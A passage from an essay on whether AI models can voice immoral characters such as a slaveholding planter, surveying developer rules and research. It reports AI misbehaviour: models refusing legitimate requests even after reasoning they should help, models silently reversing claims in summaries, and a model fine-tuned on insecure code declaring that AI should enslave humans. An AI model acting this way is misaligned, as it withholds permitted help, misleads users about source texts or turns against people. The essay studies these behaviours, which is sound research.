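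Voinea and colleagues argue that having less control over a story does not make a company less responsible for it. On the minimal standard they adopt, people are morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. Once *The Sorrows of Young Werther* was in readers' hands, Goethe could change it only by publishing a revised edition, and he could not watch people read it. A chatbot company can monitor conversations and change the product. When users of the companion app Replika reported that their chatbots were sexually harassing them, the company reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play.

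The harms Voinea and colleagues have in mind are suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth, which are easier to recognise than a gradual shift in someone's moral outlook. A company could search its logs for encouragement of self-harm, but it would have more trouble detecting when a user began to agree with the planter.

### What developers tell their models

The honesty norms in Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude itself claims that something is true, but not to performative ones, which both parties understand are not a direct expression of Claude's own view. Claude is therefore not lying when it argues an assigned side, writes a persuasive essay or plays a role that the user has set up. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise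 as their own.

This is close to Searle's theory, but the test is what the two parties understand rather than what the speaker privately intends. If the planter's speech is performative, Claude has not lied by writing it. The speech could still do harm, and Anthropic leaves that question mostly to Claude's judgment. The constitution contains few fixed rules, partly because Anthropic worries about what a model might infer from them. For example, Askell and colleagues fear that training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional would lead it to conclude "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about helping. Requiring a disclaimer on every villain's speech might lead Claude to a similar conclusion.

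In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to comply with requests for role-play and creative work without trying to impose an objective point of view. It generally wanted them not to take a stance on moral questions, except on fundamental violations of human rights. A model asked whether slavery should be legal, or whether genocide is justified, should clearly state that these are wrong. Under these rules, if a user asks for a planter's speech defending slavery and then for the model's own opinion, the model should write the speech and then say that slavery is wrong.

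Under a separate OpenAI rule for one-sided arguments, models should generally present a perspective from any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user requests it. One example was a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, where OpenAI counted a refusal as a violation. The approved answer qualifies the perspective, in the terms used here. The model writes the argument but first notes that the aspects of his rule it cites were "not necessarily ‘good’ in a moral sense", given the millions of deaths.

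Other rules set limits that framing could not remove. OpenAI did not allow its models to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join ISIS. When an answer disowned the group's views before supplying the pamphlet, OpenAI commented, "Content is disallowed, even with a disclaimer". It also banned content that demeans people for their race or religion, but permitted depictions of such content in a critical or educational context if they did not endorse or legitimise it. For instance, a model could quote an antisemitic leaflet if it identified the words as propaganda and explained the harm, but giving the leaflet's slogan with only a note that it came from the 1930s was a violation.

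The creative-work rule favours writing the planter's speech as asked, but the rule against demeaning content ranks higher in OpenAI's system, and a defence of racial slavery is hard to write without demeaning anyone. The outcome would depend largely on whether the model treated a school debate as an educational context. The leaflet example suggests that a date and a speaker's name would not be enough to make the speech acceptable, although an argument from property law is very different from a slogan calling people parasites.

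Goffman's distinction between animators and authors helps explain another of the 2025 rules. If a user pasted in a real planter's speech from the 1850s and asked for a translation, the model should generally provide one, even if it would not have written such a speech itself. It could not add new objectionable material. OpenAI reasoned that a translation does little to help someone cause harm if they already have the text.

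OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and the planter would have many of these. The version of 29 October 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also dropped most of its detailed rules about style. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, it now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

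The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, and found no change to the list of absolute prohibitions, which rules out using the models to facilitate genocide, terrorism or persecution. Despite this similarity, OpenAI may not have kept every example about Stalin or role-play. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases.

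Mowshowitz quotes a rule from the new version that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This limits what pretence can excuse. A planter in a game can "sell" a family without anything happening to anyone, but if the model uses a real email account to send a letter in the planter's name, somebody receives it.

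Meta's standards show what happens when a request for an argument is treated as sufficient reason to write it. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots were allowed to produce. The document generally prohibited hate speech but allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It also allowed a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as the chatbot added that the story was untrue, and it permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

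The planter has a name, a date and an interest in the outcome, and a history class can study him. Unlike his speech, Meta's paragraph about intelligence has no speaker except the chatbot, and it concerns living people. The user who asked for it could paste it into an argument the same day. Meta seems to have treated the user's request for this side as a frame, but other people reading the paragraph wouldn't know about the request.

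OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from documents like these, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

### When performance is also endorsement

The principle that performance is not endorsement works well for Murdoch and for the barrister because their audiences know what they are doing. In one case in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the audience may not know. A developer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. A user who has not seen that instruction asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action, and the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI marked this answer as compliant, while acknowledging that the user may not know about the instruction and that some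 intentional deception violates its policies.

The model is performing and the developer may be sincere, but the user can't see the instructions or who wrote them. Under Anthropic's definition, the answer is not performative, because only one side knows that it is a performance. The user asked what the model believes and received what looked like its belief, so for that user the answer is an endorsement. It may carry extra weight because it seems to come from a system with no stake in the matter. A sentence disclosing the assigned viewpoint would make the answer ordinary advocacy. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly addressed the problem by telling the model not to let outside developers' customisation introduce biases that undermine informed opinion where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT itself.

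A text can also lose its frame, as the student's debate speech would if it circulated without its heading. The model did nothing dishonest when it wrote the speech, and a theory of assertion gives no reason to fault it. How strangers interpret such a text is a question for research on audiences. But a ghostwriter who expects a speech to circulate has a reason to put the date and the speaker in its first sentence, where they are harder to remove.

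Sometimes it is the model that loses the frame. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts parts of it, and the user may not realise which. Those parts could include the message that set up the evening with the planter. The user would still know that this is a game, but the model would be continuing several hours of a planter's conversation with no sign of why it began.

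The opposite mistake is to take a sincere statement for part of the act. Kierkegaard told a story about a fire that broke out backstage in a theatre. A clown came out to warn the audience, who thought it was a joke and applauded. When he repeated the warning, they cheered louder. A chatbot has the same problem when it carries a notice that everything its characters say is made up. If the user playing the nephew writes what sounds like a real plan to hurt himself, and the planter urges him to call a doctor, the user may take this as more dialogue. The model would have to drop the planter role and make the change obvious. A blanket disclaimer is therefore risky, because it also covers the sentences that the company would most want a user to believe.

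OpenAI holds that a model can endorse something without asserting it. In its 2025 rules, it told models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if they would have provided the same information in another context, because "helping would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". In the same document, it warned that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". If both helping and refusing can endorse something, a model cannot avoid the problem by staying silent. This use of "endorse" is probably too broad. A librarian doesn't endorse a book by handing it over, and may leave another out of the collection only for lack of shelf space. But people do infer endorsement from such choices, and a company that answers millions of requests consistently gives them a pattern to infer it from.

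A performance can also be wrong to give even when everyone understands that it is a performance. A user who requests an ISIS pamphlet as a writing exercise knows that the model does not support ISIS. No one has lied, and on Searle's account no one has asserted anything. But the pamphlet would still work as propaganda. It could appeal to a lonely teenager even if he knew that a model had written it on request, because the appeal of belonging does not depend on who wrote the pamphlet.

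## How language models behave when asked to play immoral characters

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to voice characters such as the planter when asked, but a model that does so may still play him badly. Models in 2025 played wicked characters worse than good ones. This might be a form of imaginative resistance, a side effect of training, or a lack of skill at writing villains.

### Eight hundred characters, from saints to villains

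In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 800 characters from literary scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean, are heroic and unselfish. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but sometimes use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. The researchers gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an "expert actor".

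Another language model then scored the performance. It listed every lapse from the character's traits and rated how severe each one was, from 1 to 5. The score was

> *S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the severity ratings, *M* is the worst single rating and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. Yi and colleagues also compared two wordings of the prompt, which the last two columns show.

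| Moral level | Main test | "You are the character of…" | "You are playing the role of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 3.13 | 3.19 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.68 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.60 |

The decline from paragons to villains is modest but consistent. Under the formula, one extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the gap of 0.59 equals about one extra point of severity per character, such as a lapse rated 4 instead of 3.

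Most of the drop in the average comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, where it falls by 0.43. It falls by only 0.09 from egoists to villains. If the average fell in proportion to how evil the characters were, the
second drop should have been larger, although the four levels may not be evenly spaced. The shortage of villains in fiction can't explain the pattern either, because egoists are common. They made up 27.5% of the full collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, more than the paragons, while villains made up just 2.6%.

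The models often replaced cunning with open aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, meet. In the original story, Maeve changes her shape and tries to seduce Erawan into letting her into his tower, but he refuses. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, Maeve calls him an "arrogant fool" and Erawan threatens to send her back in pieces. Maeve also gives away the location of a key, which the scoring model treated as the worst lapse because a manipulator would not give up useful information for so little in return. If a model plays the planter like this, the history student gets a ranting bully and learns nothing about how a man who thought himself decent could defend slavery.

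Yi and colleagues blame safety training. They cite the Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained and which rank near the top for general conversation but between 10th and 16th out of 18 for villains. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and only tenth for conversation. These rankings are weak evidence about the cause, because the companies' models differ in many other ways and Qwen3-Max, rather than a Claude model, came last. The models tested also date from 2025, and the makers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, among others, have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

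The two wordings of the prompt produced almost the same scores, but this does not settle whether models refuse to inhabit a villain's outlook. A slightly clearer reminder that the villain is only a role ought to make such a refusal less likely. However, both prompts ask for the villain's own words, so the model has to speak from within his outlook either way, which Plato would have forbidden his guardians to do. A better test would compare a villain's speech with a narrator's account of the same villain.

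If the models are resisting anything here, it is portraying a villain who believes he is right, which human readers mostly accept. The models were not asked to write a story in which Joffrey actually is right.

### Lack of skill or trained restraint

A model may play a character poorly for several reasons, and a single fidelity score does not separate them. An open refusal is easy to spot, but other failures are subtler. The scoring guide for *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models stick to their roles, classifies it as a partial deviation when an antagonist softens in response to players' appeals, shows real remorse or hedges his threats. In such cases the model has qualified the character's perspective without telling the user.

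*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that training suppresses a skill models already have. The researchers wrote profiles of 106 moral and 105 immoral characters, about half of them from well-known films and series and the rest newly invented, and tested five models with public weights. Every model scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in scenes with mostly immoral characters, on a test where average scores ranged from about 19 to 45. Whether a character was famous and how the profile was laid out made little difference.

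Jun and colleagues then rewrote the profiles to reverse the characters' values. Scores fell by as much as 22 points when a moral character was made immoral, but rose by at most 3.5 when an immoral character was made moral, so rewriting may itself lower scores somewhat. The errors were mostly in characters' goals and moral beliefs, while traits such as extraversion survived fairly well. A model could apparently reproduce a villain's liveliness more easily than his goals, which are what a student most needs to understand about the planter.

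To find out when in training the problem arises, Jun and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved before and after its developers applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour answers that judges preferred over answers they rejected. Fidelity to character rose slightly in the moral scenes, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell in the immoral ones, from 13.44 to 7.01. The gap grew from 2.44, which could be due to chance, to 9.66.

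Much of the lost fidelity also came back without any further training. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Jun and colleagues calculated these scores once with the character's full profile and once with a profile stripped of its immoral traits, and then exaggerated the difference:

> adjusted score = full + α(full − stripped)

With α set to 1, fidelity in the immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for one model and from 15.78 to 24.38 for another. This procedure teaches the models nothing new, so they must already have had the ability to play these characters. The higher scores also address the concern that the model used as the judge simply preferred nice characters, since that preference should have lowered the scores.

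Lack of skill may still partly explain the lower scores for immoral scenes. Even before DPO, the average across the study's three measures was 4.53 points lower for these scenes. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation and conflict may be harder to write regardless of a model's training. Exaggerating a villain's traits also may not make him subtle.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same lies serve different ends. In one version, Ruth is a police negotiator who flatters a kidnapper, invents a deadline and hides that officers are on the roof. In the other, she is a swindler who flatters a widow, invents a deadline and hides that the investment doesn't exist. The model writes each scene once in Ruth's voice and once as a narrator describing her. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment then rate how skilfully Ruth deceives her target.

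| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model declines the swindler's part, or breaks off to condemn her | Open refusal |
| The negotiator and the swindler both lie clumsily | Lack of skill |
| The negotiator lies well, but the swindler lies clumsily in both her own voice and narration | Training has suppressed wicked content |
| The swindler is convincing in narration and clumsy in her own voice | Something close to a refusal to inhabit her outlook |

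Running the experiment on a model before and after preference training would show whether the training produced the pattern. Only the last result would closely resemble what Moran and Camp describe in readers.

### Disapproving, refusing and changing the text

Outside role-play, what a model condemns is a poor guide to what it refuses to do. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 with harmless taboo acts of the kind psychologists use to study moral dumbfounding. The models condemned these acts in much the same pattern as people do, though slightly less severely. Their ratings of bothersomeness, but not of harm, predicted how wrong they called an act. But as an agent able to act on requests, GPT-5 often helped with acts it had consistently condemned. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose.

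The preprint treats this gap between judgement and action as a serious limitation. But when an act is harmless, a model may be right to help despite disapproving. If Green is right that communities treat some subjects as off-limits even in stories, GPT-5 made the same judgement as the community but did not enforce the ban.

The opposite failure also occurs. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested whether 18 model versions from seven families would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule should not apply, but they tended to refuse anyway. A model's refusal to play the planter therefore may not reflect a judgement that playing him is wrong.

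The closest parallel to readers' resistance comes from a task that involves no acting. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise short documents written in the style of a research institution. Each of the 940 documents had two versions, one with a claim the model would accept and one with a claim it would reject, on subjects including health, social bias, general knowledge and mathematics. All 22 models and training versions were less faithful to the claims they would reject, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

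When asked to summarize documents with false or prejudiced claims about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 46.6% of cases. Gemma 3 27B often added a separate disclaimer, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful. Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of cases after preference training, compared with only 6.2% before it. A reversed summary leaves the reader believing that the document made the opposite claim.

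When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason before summarising, it often recast these documents as parody, fiction or thought experiments. Readers do something similar when they decide that the Giselda sentence must be a joke or a narrator's opinion. But models also misreported false mathematics, which suggests that the misreporting comes more from a conflict with what a model has learned is true than from moral reluctance. On disputed political and historical questions, where a model has no settled answer, nearly all summaries were faithful unless the model had to reason first.

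Users can work around a refusal more easily than a distorted answer. If a model refuses to write the planter's speech, a student can look for it elsewhere, but a student who receives a softened version, or a summary of a real planter's pamphlet with the argument reversed, doesn't know that anything is missing.

### What a dark story changes in the same conversation

A model might export something from a role, as Gendler's readers fear doing from a story. The simplest way to check is to give the model a dark story and then ask it moral questions. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way, most of them small or already old. They used 100 first-person murder stories adapted from real criminal cases and 200 stories about everyday deception, violence, invasions of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. The models answered a standard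 set of questions about moral scenarios, with and without reading the stories first.

After the murder stories, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's from 53% to 39%, while Nemotron 49B's barely changed. Across the study, Yu and colleagues report average drops of 12% to 31%, with most of the new errors in morally ambiguous cases and cases about vulnerable people. First-person stories lowered accuracy more than the same stories told in the third person, which seems to reflect the difference between taking on an outlook and reading about it.

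But lower accuracy does not mean that the models adopted the murderers' outlook. The GPT models and DeepSeek V3.2 became more tolerant of bad behaviour, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B became too strict and condemned harmless everyday conduct. Other models shifted in both directions. A reader who had adopted a murderer's outlook would hardly start condemning harmless conduct. The accuracy comparison is also between dark stories and no story, so it can't separate the effect of the darkness from the effect of having any long text before the question.

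In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant texts before moral dilemmas. Pleasant texts described scenes such as a picnic, neutral ones described routines such as getting ready for work, and unpleasant ones described things such as a foul smell. When a dilemma had a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B more than 30% less likely to choose it than when there was no text. When unpleasant texts were compared with neutral ones, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10%. For Llama, even the pleasant texts made the right choice less likely.

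A text about an ordinary bad smell can therefore produce some of the effects that Yu and colleagues attribute to immersion in dark narratives. Unpleasant texts also generally made models judge *other* people more harshly, although GPT-4.1 was hardly affected. A text about a bad smell does not endorse leaving an injured person in the road, so a model cannot have learned this from the text's outlook. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) similarly found that social pressure on moral questions moved nine models about equally in either direction. They followed nudges towards the benchmark's answer 36.8% of the time and nudges away from it 37.1% of the time. On factual questions, they followed nudges towards the right answer more often than nudges away from it. Models' moral answers seem to be easily swayed in general, which is a problem, but a different one from absorbing a villain's values.

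### Drift from the default character

Internal measurements show that a model can move away from its default character during a conversation even if nobody assigns it a role. *The Assistant Axis* used other AI systems to play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models studied stayed close to the default character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Within conversations, requests to write in a particular authorial voice also tended to push a model away, while practical questions and editing kept it close.

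The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. It predicted much less of the change from the previous reply. A practical question might therefore bring the default character back quickly, even after the model has played the planter for an hour. But users choose their messages in light of what came before, and a nephew who has spent an hour talking with the planter may not ask practical questions.

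Lu and colleagues also tested what happens one turn after a model takes on a role. They combined 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to make 2,750 openings, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the model's default character, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the default character. Each conversation had opened with an instruction to play the role, so the model may have been staying in character when it answered as the demon. The experiment shows that a role can affect the next answer, but not that the effect continues after the role ends.

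### Roles that a model learns in training

Unlike a request to play a character, training changes the model itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. Training on equally insecure code did not produce this broader change when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class.

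One explanation is that the training taught the model to play a malicious character in place of the usual assistant. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view and argues that emergent misalignment and several other safety failures activate the same internal representations of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues against it. In that study, models playing eight toxic characters, including a fanatical preacher obsessed with purity, and models trained on insecure code answered a questionnaire about moral values. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness, while the models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, and their scores on other values rose.

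None of the eight characters matched the retrained models, which counts against the idea that retraining simply replaces a model's usual character with a villain. But this evidence is limited, because eight characters are a small sample of possible villains and a deceitful villain might claim on a questionnaire to care about others.

The security-class result suggests a remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples that contain it, then leaves the instruction out when people use the finished model. Researchers have found that the behaviour then spreads less to ordinary use. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The instruction provides another explanation for the behaviour, so the training no longer implies that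 the assistant is the sort of character who would do it.

This is the clearest case of a frame affecting a model more than it affected the scores for villains. The code is equally insecure with or without the security class, but with the class, the assistant supplied it because someone asked for it.

### How far the comparison with readers holds

Readers who export an outlook from a story keep it after they finish reading. In the studies of dark stories and assigned roles, however, the story or instruction is still in the text that the model is continuing, so a changed answer may only be an attempt to fit what came before. A fair test of export would give a model the murder stories, then ask the moral questions in a new conversation without them. Unless the product stores memories between conversations, the stories could not affect those answers, because the model's weights would be unchanged.

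Readers have some control over what they keep from a book. They can recognise that a novelist wants to change their minds, argue with the book and decide that it was wrong. A model cannot do this during training, because the developer chooses the examples and the training procedure adjusts the weights. Resistance can also protect a reader's existing outlook, but a model gets no such protection from playing a villain badly, since doing so in one conversation leaves it no better prepared for the next.

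Emergent misalignment is closer to Plato's worry that children who recite the wrong parts will make them second nature. But children know when they are in a play, while a training example contains only the context that a developer includes. Suppose a company trains its next model on conversations with its current one, including the one in which it played the planter. If someone has cut the opening message that set up the role-play, the example shows an assistant defending slavery with no sign that the user asked it to play a character.

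## What hearing the other side argued teaches

The history student can learn from a textbook that planters defended slavery by citing scripture, property law and the misery of factory workers. A student who asks to hear a planter argue the case hopes to learn something more. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason to think there is more to learn, and his argument works even if the planter is entirely wrong.

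Mill argues that people who cannot answer the reasons on the other side, or have never met them, have no ground for preferring their own opinion, even if it is true and their reasons for it are good. In his words, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He adds that an opinion nobody contests gradually loses its meaning for those who hold it, and they keep repeating the words but stop acting on them. On this view, someone who has only heard that slavery was wrong may not recognise the planters' arguments for it when an employer applies them to migrant farm workers.

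Mill also thought it was not enough to hear opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach refutations. One should hear them from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest". This counts against the qualified answer, in which a model voices the planter and then adds a reply, and more strongly against the third-person summary. It also seems to rule out hearing the arguments from a model at all, since whatever a model believes, its developers do not train it to believe in slavery.

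Mill's reasons for wanting believers are practical, however. Believers usually know the most persuasive version of their case, and they try hard to win. Where an important truth has no living opponents, he thought people should imagine some and supply them with "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". Hardly anyone defends plantation slavery in public today, so Mill would presumably have allowed an imagined planter who argued his case well. The 2025 models that turned schemers into bullies would not have met that condition.

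### Believers and people playing a part

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an opponent's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments. In one, which began in 1998, participants who all favoured awarding less than $150,000 to the victim in a personal injury case sat at a partitioned table and discussed the award by computer. The experimenters scripted every message they received. In some sessions, another group member argued for a high award out of conviction. In others, she used the same words because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

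Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

In the follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same objections in every group, and only the explanation for them changed. Some groups took her for a sincere dissenter. Others knew that she was playing devil's advocate, and either knew nothing of her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she agreed with it. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter later proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced a devil's advocate. The three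 devil's advocate conditions did not differ, so the experimenter's request was enough to remove the benefit even when the group knew that the accomplice agreed with her script.

A model that writes the planter's speech on request has the same problem, however well it writes. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending, a point that also appears in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Arguments won't change a position that someone is only acting out, so you have less reason to make them, and less reason to wonder whether you are the one who is mistaken.

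A model might recover the benefit by hiding that it was asked to take a side, but it would then be deceiving the user about what it thinks. For slavery, it can honestly present the case of someone who believed it. George Fitzhugh's book *Cannibals All!* (1857) sincerely argues that slaves were better off than free labourers. A model can quote him, explain his references and help the student find the weak steps. Where believers have left a written record, their own words meet Mill's demand better than an imitation does, although Fitzhugh cannot answer the student's objections.

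Nemeth's experiments show that a devil's advocate is worse than a sincere dissenter. They provide less evidence on whether a devil's advocate is better than no opponent at all, but other research suggests that it is. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which concluded that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since 1969 of devil's advocacy and of dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the opponent also offers a rival plan. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with working managers, supported dialectical inquiry. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on intelligence analysis, drew on a random sample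 of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works.

Disagreement also has drawbacks. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups whose members each held different pieces of the relevant facts made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion. But they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

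Assigned and sincere opposition can also work together. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups did so less when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may therefore be most useful when someone in the group already has doubts.

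These groups were all trying to make a good decision, but the history student is trying to understand a view already known to be wrong, so research on teaching is more relevant there.

### Two ways to teach with assigned roles

In structured academic controversy, students argue a side that their teacher has given them and then argue the other one. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, promote the method as a way to put intellectual conflict to educational use. The usual version runs as follows:

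1. The teacher chooses a topic with at least two well-documented positions and prepares a packet of material for each.
2. Students form groups of four, and each group splits into two pairs. One pair studies the case for the proposition and the other the case against.
3. Each pair presents its case while the other listens.
4. The pairs question and rebut each other.
5. They swap sides, and each pair argues for the position it has just attacked.
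6. All four drop their assigned positions and try to write a statement they can agree on.

Structured academic controversy differs from an ordinary debate because students swap sides. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *What is Structured Academic Controversy?* (2025), this forces them to consider both sides. It also keeps any student from arguing only for the worse one.

One experiment by Johnson and colleagues compared the method with debate and with individual study, in which each student received all the material for both sides. Students in the controversy groups searched most actively for further information, reconsidered their own positions most and changed their attitudes most, followed by students in the debate groups. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson had 36 engineering students discuss hazardous waste and energy production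 for five days each, either through controversy or by seeking agreement. Both conditions ended with similar achievement and attitudes. The method's developers ran both studies, so independent trials would be worth more than another from the same group. Harry (2023), writing as a university teacher in *Structured Academic Controversy*, recommends a variant of the method only "in quite specific conditions".

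In "Reacting to the Past", which the historian Mark Carnes began at Barnard College in the 1990s, students stay in a role for weeks. The instructor first teaches the historical background and the main texts. Each student then receives a role sheet with a biography and goals. Some students belong to factions, which have to win over the undecided students. The students run the sessions, giving speeches and writing papers in character, while the instructor advises. Their votes can lead to outcomes that differ from the historical ones. At the end everyone steps out of role and compares the game with what happened. The game set in Athens in 403 BC uses Plato's *Republic*, so students learn about his objection to imitation while playing Athenians themselves. Another game, set in the United States in 1845, includes defenders of slavery.

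Nemeth complains that nobody can persuade a role-player. The undecided characters partly solve this problem because their players are allowed to change their minds. This gives speakers a reason to find arguments that persuade listeners rather than ones that merely sound like the period.

In 2009 Steven Stroessner and colleagues compared students in Reacting seminars with students in other first-year seminars. The Reacting students gained in self-esteem, empathy and the belief that people can change. They also became better at making an oral argument, but their writing improved no more than the other students' did. They came to see events as less under their own control, which is a plausible lesson of history. The study measured general traits and skills. It did not test whether students who had played a historical figure could explain that figure's outlook better than students who had read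 about him, which is what a model's developer would most like to know.

### Language models as opponents

A model can argue the other pair's side at any hour and has no stake in winning. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives another reason to use one. People assigned to play devil's advocate often struggle to argue points they don't believe and end up with superficial objections. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a model challenged groups predicting risk. Under the right conditions it improved their decisions, and the groups examined the information more carefully. Most such research uses tasks with checkable answers, but the 2026 study uses design problems, where an agent argues with a novice designer turn by turn.

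People who have worked with such an opponent give it mixed reviews. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played devil's advocate in groups where some members had less standing than others. One junior member felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI if the outcome was going to be the same. Participants described its effect on decisions as subtle. As in the experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, an assigned opponent seems to have helped somebody who already disagreed.

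None of these trials tested what listeners understood after a model defended an atrocity. They are much more direct evidence for using a model to challenge a user's plan than for having it voice the planter. Arguing well is also different from persuading an audience, and a model can be persuasive without accurately describing what anyone believes.

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of faithfulness called the ideological Turing test. A person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that readers cannot tell the imitation from the statements of real believers. Anthropic's political even-handedness evaluation, published in November 2025, has a related aim. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. A judge model then checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged.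 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

These scores come from models that have since been replaced, and they measure whether a model treats two sides alike. A model could pass by misrepresenting both sides equally, and no believers took part in the judging. In a 2025 study with 3,200 participants, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared models with real people. When asked to answer as members of various demographic groups, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine a group would say than to what its members say. If the same thing happens with moral outlooks, a planter voiced by a model will sound like a modern critic's idea of a planter. Since no planter of the 1850s can judge the result, a researcher could mix model-written passages with unfamiliar ones from real pamphlets and ask historians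 to pick out the imitations.

### Wanting to know why

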